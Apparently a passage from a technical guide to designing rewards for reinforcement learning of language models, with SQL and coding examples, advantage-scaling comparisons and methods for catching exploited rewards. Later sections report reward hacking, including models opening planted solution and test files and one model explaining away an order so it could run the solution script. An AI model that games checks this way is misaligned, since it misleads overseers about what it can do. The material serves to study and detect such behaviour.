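| Static analysis | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |

On HumanEval, the similarity reward beat the reward based on running tests by nearly 12 points. But a reward that only checked whether the output contained code in the right format did almost as well, so most of that lead has little to do with closeness to the reference. The similarity reward was clearly better than the format check only on MBPP, where it led by 2.5 points.

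Ouyang and colleagues also divided their training problems by difficulty and found that similarity worked better on the easier ones, while static analysis was more reliable on the harder ones. A likely reason is that easy problems have only a few natural solutions, so a correct program will probably resemble the reference, whereas hard problems may have several quite different solutions.

### When a distance is trustworthy

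Distance from the right answer is a good reward when each small reduction in it makes the output better at the task. An amplifier with 80% of the gain it needs is closer to working than one with 60%, and the circuit project described earlier gave partial credit accordingly. Distance also suited the exact film quotation in the experiment by Clay and colleagues, because there was only one right answer and every corrected character brought the output closer to it. However, near copies scored almost as well as exact ones.

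Distances are much less reliable when there are many right answers, or when one small error ruins the result. Measuring the distance to the nearest right answer, as the solver did in Countdown, solves the first problem, but few practical tasks have a complete list of right answers. Solving the second means rewarding a correct answer much more than the best near miss, which requires a way to recognise correct answers exactly.

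Developers can test a distance-based reward before training if they have even a slow or expensive way to check correctness. They sample several attempts at each of a hundred or so tasks, mark each attempt right or wrong, and calculate its distance-based score. Then they pair each right attempt with each wrong attempt at the same task and calculate the percentage of pairs in which the right one scores higher. A result near 50% means the score is no better than chance at distinguishing right attempts from wrong ones.

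Even when the figure is high, the distance may rank wrong attempts poorly against each other, and ranking them is the reason for using it. The best check is to read the highest-scoring failures and see what it would take to fix them. If most need one small correction, the distance helps the model learn to reach the answer. If most would need a fresh start, the model can earn more reward by making its attempts look more like the answer without ever solving the task.

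## Choosing and combining rewards for a given model

The same four attempts can push a model in three different directions, depending on the reward. Suppose a database question asks how many distinct customers ordered in May. The right answer is 40, and the model writes these queries:

| Attempt | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, correct but in an unusual form | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM (SELECT DISTINCT customer_id FROM orders WHERE month = 5)` | 40 |
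| B, without `DISTINCT` | `SELECT COUNT(customer_id) FROM orders WHERE month = 5` | 43 |
| C, on the wrong table | `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM invoices WHERE month = 5` | 40, by coincidence |
| D, with a bracket missing | `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id FROM orders WHERE month = 5` | error |

A keyword reward might give 1 to any query that contains both `DISTINCT` and `orders`. An execution reward gives 1 to any query that returns 40. A numerical closeness reward subtracts the relative error from 1, so B earns 1 − 3/40 = 0.925. The table gives each score, followed by its GRPO advantage in brackets.

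| Attempt | Keywords | Execution | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+0.63) |
| B | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.00) | 0.925 (+0.46) |
| C | 0 (−1.00) | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+0.63) |
| D | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.73) |

All three rewards reinforce the correct query, but each also reinforces a wrong one. With the keyword reward, the model would learn to use the expected words whether or not the query runs. With the execution reward, it would learn to write queries that run and return the right number, including C. Training on many questions should correct that mistake, because the invoices table will usually give a different count in other months.

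The closeness reward reinforces B nearly as strongly as A. This fault is more serious because leaving out `DISTINCT` often inflates a count by only a few per cent, so the same mistake would earn nearly the full reward on many questions. B's advantage is positive here partly because D lowers the group's average to 0.73. If the fourth attempt had been correct, B's advantage would have been −1.73. A closeness reward can therefore strengthen a mistake while the model still writes many broken queries, and weaken it later.

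### Partial credit for the contents of a table

A distance that compares results cell by cell handles B better. Papicchio, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Think2SQL*, built a reward from three such measures:

- **Cell precision** is the share of cells in the model's result that also appear in the reference result.
- **Cell recall** is the share of cells in the reference result that also appear in the model's.
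- **Tuple cardinality** compares the number of rows, dividing the smaller number by the larger.

If the question asks for players' names and the model returns names and surnames, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and the row-count score is 1. The row count matters when a missing `DISTINCT` repeats some rows, because the repeated cells still match the reference.

The three measures combine into a quality score Q between 0 and 1. In the version that worked best for the smallest model, a query must run before it can earn anything:

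$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the query does not run} \\ 0.1 & \text{if it runs, has the right format and } Q \le 0.1 \\ Q & \text{if it runs and } Q > 0.1 \end{cases}$$

In the May example, B returns the right number of rows but no matching cells. If the three measures count equally, B's reward is 0.33 and its advantage is −0.58, so training would make B less likely. A result of 1,000 would also receive 0.33, because this reward doesn't measure how far off a number is.

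Papicchio and colleagues compared this gated reward with two weighted sums. Both sums gave 0.05 for the right format. The sparse sum added 0.95 for an exactly matching result, while the dense sum added 0.95 × Q. They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on BIRD, using groups of 16 attempts, and tested them on BIRD's development questions. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with GRPO's usual scaling.

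| Model | Untrained | Sparse | Dense, summed | Dense, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 49.0 | 54.5 | 55.8 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 | 55.5 | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 55.2 | 61.1 | 61.3 | 58.8 |

The smallest model scored 5.1 points higher with the gated reward than with the sparse one, while the largest scored 2.3 points lower. Papicchio and colleagues conclude that small models need dense rewards and large ones do well with sparse rewards. They suggest that the 14-billion-parameter model may have exploited the minimum reward of 0.1, but they show no outputs that confirm this. The summed dense reward worked as well as the sparse one at that size, so the problem was specific to the gated reward and not to partial credit in general.

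The trained 4-billion-parameter model also matched OpenAI's o3, which scored 59.8 on the same questions. This is impressive for its size, but o3 dates from April 2025 and was not trained on BIRD, whose reference queries have their own conventions and many errors. On questions about medical records, which were not in the training data, the small model scored 33.5 and o3 40.8.

### How the scaling of advantages changes the result

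Those results depend heavily on a setting separate from the reward, which is whether and how GRPO divides by a standard deviation. Group scaling, the usual choice, divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Batch scaling divides by the standard deviation of scores across all the prompts in the training batch. The third option is not to divide.

The difference is clearest in a group whose scores are almost equal. The table gives the advantage of the best attempt and of each of the other three, assuming a standard deviation of 0.4 across the batch.

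| Rewards in the group | Group scaling | Batch scaling | No scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58 | +1.88, −0.63 | +0.75, −0.25 |
| 0.11, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | +1.73, −0.58 | +0.02, −0.01 | +0.0075, −0.0025 |

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that when one attempt in a group scores slightly higher than the rest, group scaling treats that lead like the difference between success and failure, even if it is only one hundredth of a point. If the lead comes from noise in the reward, the model learns from that noise as strongly as it would from a real success.

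With strictly right-or-wrong rewards, the choice of scaling matters much less. The standard deviations of any two mixed groups of eight differ by a factor of at most 1.51, so group scaling can't distort their relative weights very much. However, not dividing by the standard deviation weakens the updates from hard problems. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives formulas for the size of this effect. With the division, a group with one success in eight gets 66% of the weight of an evenly split group, but without it only 44%.

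Most direct comparisons have found small effects. *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning models, found no significant difference between the three options. *SeeUPO* (2026) tested models that use software tools and got 63.6% with batch scaling and 62.4% with group scaling on one benchmark, and 58.0% and 58.2% on another. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K without the division scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for the standard method. The average gain of about 1 point is smaller than the 1.5-point difference between the two runs.

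In the Think2SQL experiments, however, the scaling decided which reward came out ahead. These are the same models and rewards under all three options:

| Model | Scaling | Sparse | Dense, summed | Dense, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | group | 54.5 | 55.8 | 59.6 |
| 4B | batch | 58.2 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| 4B | none | 57.2 | 58.0 | 56.2 |
| 8B | group | 55.5 | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| 8B | batch | 58.8 | 56.0 | 56.8 |
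| 8B | none | 57.0 | 55.3 | 55.2 |
| 14B | group | 61.1 | 61.3 | 58.8 |
| 14B | batch | 61.4 | 61.5 | 61.0 |
| 14B | none | 60.9 | 59.4 | 59.9 |

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the gated reward's 5.1-point lead disappears with either of the other options. Averaged over all three options, the gated reward leads the sparse one by 1.2 points at 4 billion parameters, but trails it by 0.5 at 8 billion and 1.2 at 14 billion. The trend is in the direction Papicchio and colleagues describe, but it is small.

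It may also be chance, because they trained every model with the same random seed. Their margins of error come from testing one trained model three times, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs. This variation may be large, because the gated and summed dense rewards differ by at most 0.05 for any correctly formatted query, yet with group scaling the 4-billion-parameter models trained on them differ by 3.8 points.

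The small reward for format could explain why the sparse reward did badly with group scaling. If all 16 queries in a group are wrong and one of them also lacks the required tags, fifteen earn 0.05 and one earns 0. Group scaling then gives each of the fifteen an advantage of +0.26, even though they are wrong, and gives the other −3.87. With batch scaling, the same difference would have little effect. Papicchio and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so the explanation is untested. Changing the scaling is still worth trying before building a more elaborate reward, because it usually takes one line in a configuration file.

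### Model size or starting success rate

If small models really needed dense rewards, the smallest should need them most. A hobby project called *Binary Beats Tiered* tested this with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on GSM8K. After supervised fine-tuning on 1,024 examples, the model trained with either a plain right-or-wrong reward or a tiered one. The tiered reward used the closeness c of the model's answer to the correct one, from 0 to 1:

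| Attempt | Tiered reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | 8.0 | 1 |
| Right answer, wrong format | 3.2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, right format | 1.6 + 1.2c | 0 |
| Wrong answer, wrong format | 1.2c | 0 |
| No number found | 0 | 0 |

The binary reward raised accuracy from 25.8% to 35.9%, and the tiered reward raised it from 25.2% to 33.2%. Each reward had only one run. When the developer later repeated a single configuration with three random seeds, the scores ranged from 36.1% to 40.0%, a wider spread than the 2.7-point gap between the two rewards' final scores. The experiment shows that a very small model can learn well from a binary reward, but not that binary rewards are better than tiered ones.

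A likely reason is that this model already solved a quarter of the problems, so most of its groups would have contained both successes and failures. On this view, the starting success rate determines how dense a reward must be, and size matters only because smaller models tend to start lower. The earlier studies mostly fit this view. Partial credit helped the 0.8-billion-parameter search model, which began at 9%. In the film-quotation experiment, it helped most when the starting rate was around 0.5%.

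The strongest support comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots by patterns of coloured tape, so that no model could have seen it. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed every problem in one family of puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Training it with a pass-or-fail reward achieved nothing. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 updates, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct.

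Sun and colleagues succeeded by warming up the model on partial credit, then switching to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. This is an exception to the film-quotation and AIME experiments, where models that started at zero stayed there. The puzzles in the family all resemble one another, so a single discovery could solve them all. A mixed set of practical tasks is therefore unlikely to improve so abruptly.

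In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried the same sequence on ordinary programming problems, with a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve many of them. They used partial credit for the first 256 of 768 updates and the pass-or-fail reward for the rest. The final pass@1 was 40.6%, the same as with the pass-or-fail reward throughout. Starting with partial credit seems to help only when the model has no successes to learn from.

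The Think2SQL results are harder to interpret. The 4-billion-parameter model began at 49%, so a sparse reward should have been enough, and it was with batch scaling or no scaling. But 49% is an average, so many groups may still have had identical scores. Bay and Yearick calculated from the measured success rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would have identical scores. Without the success rate for each BIRD question, it's impossible to know how much signal the sparse reward gave.

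Some evidence suggests that sparse rewards can also work for small models. In the tool-use study, rewarding only solved tasks worked best, even though the smallest trained model repaired fewer than 8% of the programs. In *CogniSQL-R1-Zero*, Gajjar, Sikchi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a sparse reward for correct results and format, and it reached 59.97% on BIRD. They didn't compare it with the same model trained on a dense reward, so this result shows only that a sparse reward can work at that size.

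A model's success rate before training is therefore a better guide than its size, but developers can use it mainly to judge whether a sparse reward can work, and a dense reward might still be worse than a sparse one.

### When a warm start helps

The starting success rate also affects the value of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Papicchio and colleagues compared several starting points for the 4-billion-parameter model, always using the gated reward.

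| Starting point | BIRD before | BIRD after | Medical records after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
| Fine-tuned on Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning and queries | 55.5 | 59.4 | 26.2 |
| Base model in its built-in reasoning mode | 52.0 | 49.2 | 24.0 |

Fine-tuning gave the model a better start, but its final result was no better on BIRD and worse on medical records. The researchers think the fine-tuning examples made the model explore less. The built-in reasoning mode did worst, possibly because it tends to produce long reasoning and training ignored outputs that exceeded the 4,096-token limit.

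A warm start was more useful when the procedure was unfamiliar. In *TRUST-SQL*, Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to query databases whose structure they don't see in advance. The model has to look up tables and columns, commit to a list of the ones it needs, write a query and confirm it. Before this training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered 29.3% of BIRD questions correctly under these conditions. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 59.9%, and a warm start followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 64.9%. Without the warm start, the model learned to request every table and column in its first turn instead of looking for the ones it needed.

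### Partial credit that misranks failures

A dense reward gives a model more feedback, but that feedback can train it in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing a pass-or-fail reward with one based on the share of tests passed. They used three models and trained one of them with two different algorithms.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, share of tests | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, share of tests |
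|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit made little difference to pass@1 except in the 4-billion-parameter model, where it lowered the score by 2.2 points. It lowered pass@16 every time. With GRPO, the first model did improve faster early in training when given partial credit, but this advantage was smaller with RLOO, which has no group scaling.

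To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 392 problems on which all 16 attempts had failed. Another model compared each failed program with a working solution and judged whether a small correction would fix it or its whole approach was wrong. For 318 of the problems, the attempts included both kinds of failure. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best-scoring program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best-scoring fixable one.

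One problem asked for the product of all the other numbers in a grid at each position. A brute-force program multiplied everything into one enormous number and passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program used the right method but failed every test because of a logical error. Partial credit therefore reinforced the brute-force program and discouraged the one that used the right method.

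In 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), at least one program with a wrong approach had a positive advantage while a fixable one had a negative advantage. This is less serious than it sounds, because one such pair among 16 attempts is enough for a problem to count. But updates from these groups barely changed the measured probability of a correct solution, because the useful and harmful updates largely cancelled out.

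*ACE-SQL* (2026) reports a similar result for choosing which database columns a query needs. A reward for selecting exactly the right columns improved this step by 2.7 points. A reward with partial credit improved it by only 0.8 points but lowered the whole system's accuracy by 1.5, possibly because it favoured selections that were reasonable but incomplete.

Another objection to partial credit is that it dilutes the signal from correct answers. *Physics-R1* (2026) makes this argument for a right-or-wrong reward over one with five parts. If the bonuses vary evenly over a range of Δ and p is the success rate, the advantage of a correct answer falls to about

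$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p) + \Delta^2/12}}$$

With the paper's Δ of 0.45, this lowers the advantage from 1.00 to 0.97 at a success rate of 50%, and from 4.36 to 3.74 at 5%. The loss is modest, so misranked failures are the bigger concern.

Dense rewards can also take a lot of compute. One way to score each step of a solution is to have the model finish the solution several times from that step and count how often it succeeds. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* The extra completions made up 91% of all the tokens generated. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the dense reward did better for the same number of updates, but scored 14.3 points lower for the same number of tokens and 7.8 points lower for the same training time.

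### Adding rewards or gating them

Most developers have to combine several checks. A weighted sum adds their scores. A gate gives credit for one check only if the attempt has passed another. In the May example, suppose the right result and the right keywords are worth 0.5 each. The gated version counts the keywords only if the result is right. In the last column, a query gets a single point if it passes both checks.

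| Attempt | Sum | Keywords gated on the result | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1 (+1.41) | 1 (+1.51) | 1 (+1.73) |
| B, without `DISTINCT` | 0 (−1.41) | 0 (−0.90) | 0 (−0.58) |
| C, wrong table | 0.5 (0.00) | 0.5 (+0.30) | 0 (−0.58) |
| D, does not run | 0.5 (0.00) | 0 (−0.90) | 0 (−0.58) |

The sum gives the broken query as much credit as the one that ran, while the gate gives it nothing. Requiring both checks also removes the reward for C, but it gives the sparsest reward of the three and would reject a correct query that found the distinct customers with `GROUP BY` instead of `DISTINCT`. A sensible gate requires the more reliable check and uses the less reliable one as a bonus.

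Jian and colleagues tested this with an extra reward for listing the right tables and columns before writing the query.

| Use of the extra reward | Accuracy on BIRD |
|---|---|
| None, only the query's result and format count | 60.9% |
| Added to the final score | 58.7% |
| Credited to the look-up stage, whether or not the query is right | 52.7% |
| Credited to the look-up stage, only if the query is right | 64.5% |
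| The same, with partial credit for lists that include extra columns | 64.0% |

Adding the extra reward to the final score gave worse results than leaving it out. It helped only when Jian and colleagues applied it to the tokens from the look-up stage and withheld it from wrong queries. When wrong queries also received it, the model spent more turns looking things up and answered fewer questions correctly. Withholding it from wrong queries made a difference of nearly 12 points, while the choice between exact and partial credit made a difference of 0.5. Raising the weight of the extra reward from 0.25 to 0.375 lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 54.2%, because the model kept exploring instead of writing the query.

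Weighted sums have another weakness when combined with group scaling. Suppose a group contains two attempts and there are two rewards of 1 point each. If one attempt earns no points, its advantage is −1 and the other's is +1, whether the other earns one point or both. *GDPO* (2026) avoids this by scaling each reward separately before adding the results, so an attempt that earned both points would get an advantage of +2 in this example.

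A cap on partial credit is a milder alternative to a gate. *SQL-ASTRA* (2026) gives partial credit for each column whose values match the reference, ignoring how they combine into rows. If the right answer is that Ann lives in Leeds and Bob in York, a query that puts Ann in York and Bob in Leeds matches both columns, but both of its rows are wrong. *SQL-ASTRA* therefore caps the reward for matching columns below the reward for a correct result.

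*Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025) instead makes the reward for a fully correct result much larger than any partial credit. This would fix the closeness reward in the May example. If a result of exactly 40 earned 10 points instead of 1, B's advantage would fall from +0.46 to −0.90. But the larger reward has no effect in a group without a correct attempt.

An extra check is most useful when it detects a fault that the main reward misses. *Reward Blindness* (Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied queries that join an unnecessary table. Such a query may return the right result but run slowly, and it can break if the database changes. In a simulation where the extra join never altered the result, 2,000 updates with an execution reward left the share of queries with this fault unchanged at 20%, while the share with errors in the filter conditions fell from 30% to 0.4%.

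In another simulation, the extra join altered the result 30% of the time. After 500 updates, 5.4% of queries still had the extra join with the execution reward alone, compared with 2.1% when the reward included a perfect check for it. A check that wrongly flagged 20% of good queries and missed 10% of faulty ones still lowered the rate to 3.3%. These simulations use simplified errors, so real models may respond differently. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues estimate that nine existing checks, which need no language model, take only about 30 milliseconds per query and find 45 to 60% of errors in meaning.

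### Making the choice

The simplest reward that gives enough signal is a good default. If most groups contain both successes and failures, a right-or-wrong check is probably enough, and spare time is better spent making that check accurate. If nearly all groups contain only failures, partial credit is worth trying as a warm-up before switching to the right-or-wrong check once full successes appear.

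When two rewards give similar results, training with each a second time is more informative than trying a third reward. A difference of two or three points between single runs is too small to justify a more complicated reward.

| | Pattern-matching | Execution-output | Distance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sparsity** | sparse for an exact answer, dense for keywords or format | sparse, unless it gives credit for stages or individual tests | dense, though overlap measures can be zero for distant attempts |
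| **Precision** | very high for short, fixed answers; low for keywords | high with thorough tests and correct references; about 67% for queries checked on one small database | low if any positive score counts as success; higher if only an exact match earns full marks |
| **Cost** | almost nothing to run | a sandbox or database, and from milliseconds to tens of seconds per attempt | little for text; as much as execution when comparing results |
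| **Typical exploit** | producing the expected words or format without doing the task | passing weak tests, or calling an existing function instead of writing one | settling for a near miss or copying the look of the reference |

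## Catching exploited rewards and testing the trained model

The average reward rises whether a model learns the task or an exploit. Telling the two apart requires at least one measurement that the reward doesn't use, taken both during training and at the end.

### Keeping a second measure

The second measure scores the same kind of output in a different way. It could run a database query on a copy of the database with different rows, or check a program with tests that the developer left out of the reward. It can be much slower than the reward because it runs only on a couple of hundred held-out tasks each time the training program saves a checkpoint (a copy of the model).

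A small experiment with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 shows how quickly reward can stop tracking accuracy. The developer trained the model on 100 GSM8K problems and rewarded it only for using the required answer tags. A second measure checked whether the last number in each output was the right answer.

| Training step | Outputs with the tags (the reward) | Right answers (the second measure) |
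|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.8% | 22.8% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 6.0% |
| 40 | 99.8% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 2.5% |

With a reward for tags alone, the model lost about three-quarters of its arithmetic accuracy in 20 steps. This reward could hardly have improved the arithmetic, but such a large loss is more surprising. By step 20, nearly every attempt earned the same score, so training had no signal left that might have restored accuracy. In another run, the developer gave 0.7 for the right number and 0.3 for the tags, and both accuracy and tag use rose.

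### Reading samples and records

Average scores don't show how a model earns its reward, so someone has to read outputs at each checkpoint. If 5% of outputs contain an exploit, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. The highest-scoring outputs are also worth reading, as are those that pass the reward but fail the second measure.

The model's reasoning may become hard to read. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that RLVR allows a model's language to drift without limit from ordinary usage, while supervised fine-tuning does not. In Koller's experiments, the drift arose on tasks that the starting model could not already do. Strange reasoning makes exploits harder to spot, though it may not otherwise matter in a model that only has to return a query.

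A few other records cost almost nothing to keep:

| Record | Warning sign | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Output length | sudden shortening or growth | a stock answer, padding, or outputs hitting the token limit |
| Error types | one error disappears while another grows | the model has moved to failures that cost less |
| Share of groups with equal scores | a steady rise | the model has mastered the tasks, or has found one answer that always earns the same score |
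| Entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) | an abrupt change | the model is losing its language skills, or settling on a single approach |

None of these is conclusive by itself, since a shorter output may just be a better one. A rising reward beside a flat second measure doesn't prove exploitation either. In a further run of the 0.5-billion-parameter experiment, the model earned its reward only when the right number was inside the tags. The average reward rose from 10% to 27%, mostly because the model learned where to put its answer. The share of outputs with tags rose from 42% to 89%, while the share of tagged outputs with the right answer rose only from 24% to 30%. Learning to use the tags was useful, but the model's arithmetic improved much less than its reward did.

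### Stopping, repairing and restarting

Once developers confirm an exploit, they should stop the run, correct the reward and restart from a checkpoint that predates the exploit, as the PowerShell researchers did over several rounds. That checkpoint often comes before the jump in reward, because an exploit has to appear occasionally before training can make it common. Developers can usually find where the exploit began by reading the saved samples backwards from the jump.

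Continuing training from the exploited model saves computing, but the model can start with a very low success rate under the corrected reward. If 99% of its attempts use the exploit and the corrected reward gives them all zero, only 7.7% of groups of eight will contain even one attempt that doesn't use it, and that attempt may be wrong.

Before training restarts, it makes sense to run the corrected reward on the saved outputs. The exploits should now score badly, and legitimate attempts should keep their scores. The saved exploits can then serve as permanent test cases for the scoring program, in case a later repair reopens an old gap.

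Sometimes no clean checkpoint exists because supervised fine-tuning taught the shortcut, as probably happened with some of the GPU-kernel models. In that case, the developer has to remove the bad examples and repeat the fine-tuning.

### Planting a shortcut on purpose

Reading samples catches an exploit only if the reader recognises it. An alternative is to put a known shortcut into some tasks and record whether the model takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) set out this idea and tested it on text games. Each planted shortcut comes with a function that returns 1 if an action triggers the shortcut and 0 otherwise, so no human or model has to judge the output.

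In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. They added a folder called `admin` containing the task's solution and tests, as if left there by accident. A file watcher logged every time the model opened one of these files. They tested five large models under five conditions, ranging from no warning to an explicit order not to read the folder.

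OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of tasks when the prompt contained no warning. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions lowered this to 15.9%, a hint about an information leak lowered it to 5.7%, and an explicit instruction not to access solutions or tests lowered it to zero. Prompting was much less effective with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which opened the files in 47.7% of tasks without a warning, 59.8% with the general instruction, and 16.3% with the explicit one.

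The general instruction is the most realistic condition, because developers can't warn a model about a weakness they haven't found. It helped most models, but it doesn't replace fixing the reward.

These rates are a lower bound on total exploitation, because the watcher detects only access to the planted files. They may also overstate deliberate cheating. The note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them, and a model can open a file without using it. A command that searches every file for a word would presumably trigger the watcher too. In one task without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. In another, under the explicit order, GLM-5.2 ran the solution script and then reasoned that the order covered only reading it. A person therefore still has to judge what each logged access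 means.

A low rate for one shortcut is also weak evidence about the rates for others. The four models other than Gemini also took two other tests of exploitation. They used the shortcut in 78 to 100% of tasks on one test, where no honest solution could pass, and in at most 2% on the other.

Roth and colleagues did not test small models, but their method is easy to adapt. For a model that writes database queries, a developer could add a table called `expected_results` to some test databases and log every query that reads it. For models that only write programs, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The collection has a faulty checker for each kind and one secure checker. A program that passes a faulty checker but fails the secure one has probably exploited the fault.

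The planted shortcut must not earn any reward during training, or the model will learn to use it. The model also needs retesting with the shortcut as training continues. Gupta and Joshi point out that a model too weak to produce an exploit can't learn it, so an early checkpoint that doesn't use the shortcut may only be unable to.

### Control runs with random rewards

Developers can use a control run to measure how much of the improvement came from the information in the reward. They repeat the training with the same model and prompts but a less informative reward. They can use a format-only reward, or they can use a random reward so that it carries no information about the outputs.

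*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran the random-reward experiment mentioned earlier, and several other controls, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already had extra training in mathematics. Before these experiments, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The most common answer in 64 of the model's own attempts | 27.1 points |
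| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 points |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 points |
| An answer in the required box, right or wrong | 13.8 points |

The random run shows that most of the gain needed no information about correctness. A developer who had tried only the second reward would have thought it an excellent substitute for correct answers. Among other models, the general Qwen2.5 models improved with most of these rewards, though random rewards were less reliable in smaller models. Llama and Olmo models mostly stayed level or got worse unless the reward was informative.

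Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python, although nothing runs the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training, even when the rewards were random.

Using code more often probably explains only part of the gain. Before training, the model's accuracy was 60.9% when it used code and 28.0% when it didn't. It used code in 65% of answers, which gives an expected score of 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4%, the same as its actual score. Using code every time at the same accuracy would raise the score to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. Training with the random reward produced nearly twice that gain, so the answers must also have improved in some other way or become easier for the scoring program to read.

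### Why would a random reward do anything?

A random reward favours no answer over any other, so the updates it produces should cancel out on average. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations for why they apparently don't.

One is the clip in GRPO, which most software applies to each token. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4% before the clip stops the update. For a token at 90%, the upper limit would be 108%, which is impossible to reach, so the clip never stops its rise. It still stops the token's fall at 72%. Repeated random updates could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write, such as Python.

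Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the gains from uninformative rewards also disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which was written after the model's training data. Uninformative rewards changed scores there by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

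The last explanation is that stronger models benefit regardless of their family. Its supporters argue that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and report gains in models other than Qwen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, and disputes that its own training data overlapped with Qwen's. The question is still open because the studies use different prompts, settings and models.

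Clay and colleagues argue that the range of training prompts matters as well as the model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, using random scores between 0 and 1 as rewards. They used a narrow training set of 100 mathematics prompts and a broad one of 10,000 prompts on many subjects.

Qwen again improved at mathematics when trained on the narrow set, but on the broad set it barely improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another. Olmo 3 did badly on both sets. On the broad set, a version that had had supervised fine-tuning suddenly got worse at mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions at around step 400, just as its entropy jumped. On the narrow set, its entropy fell slightly and its accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 86% to about 32%. Its scores for general knowledge (MMLU) fell only from about 65% to 62%, and for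 instruction-following (IFEval) from 79% to 77%.

The researchers conclude that narrow training strengthens what a model already tends to do, which helps or harms it depending on whether those habits are good. This explanation fits Qwen better than Olmo 3. Olmo 3 was already right 86% of the time, so its habits were mostly good and strengthening them should have raised its score. One training set was also 100 times larger than the other, which makes it hard to separate the effect of narrow subject matter from the effect of repeating the same prompts.

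Whatever the explanation, random rewards are harmless or even helpful in some models and destructive in others, so a result from one model family can't replace a control run on another. Shao and colleagues recommend testing any new reward on several families. A developer who needs only one model can skip that but should still run the control on that model.

A control run takes about as much compute as an ordinary one. In the larger Qwen model, most of the effect appeared within 50 steps, but the 1.5-billion-parameter version took more than 100 steps to respond to random rewards. A control that stops too early could therefore miss the effect in a small model.

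*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that the same run can also measure what a starting model can already do without being told what is correct. In that study, models trained with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens scored very differently depending on whether a mathematics instruction came with the strings. So even without real problems in the training data, the instruction brought out useful behaviour that training could then strengthen.

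### One run, different verdicts

A trained model's score depends on the program that finds its answer and on how the model picks each token. The experiment with the 0.5-billion-parameter model measured both effects. The developer compared three ways of finding the answer on 500 outputs, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to identify the answer the model had actually given.

| Rule for accepting an answer | Precision | Recall |
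|---|---|---|
| The right number appears anywhere | 70% | 96% |
| The last number is right | 96% | 91% |
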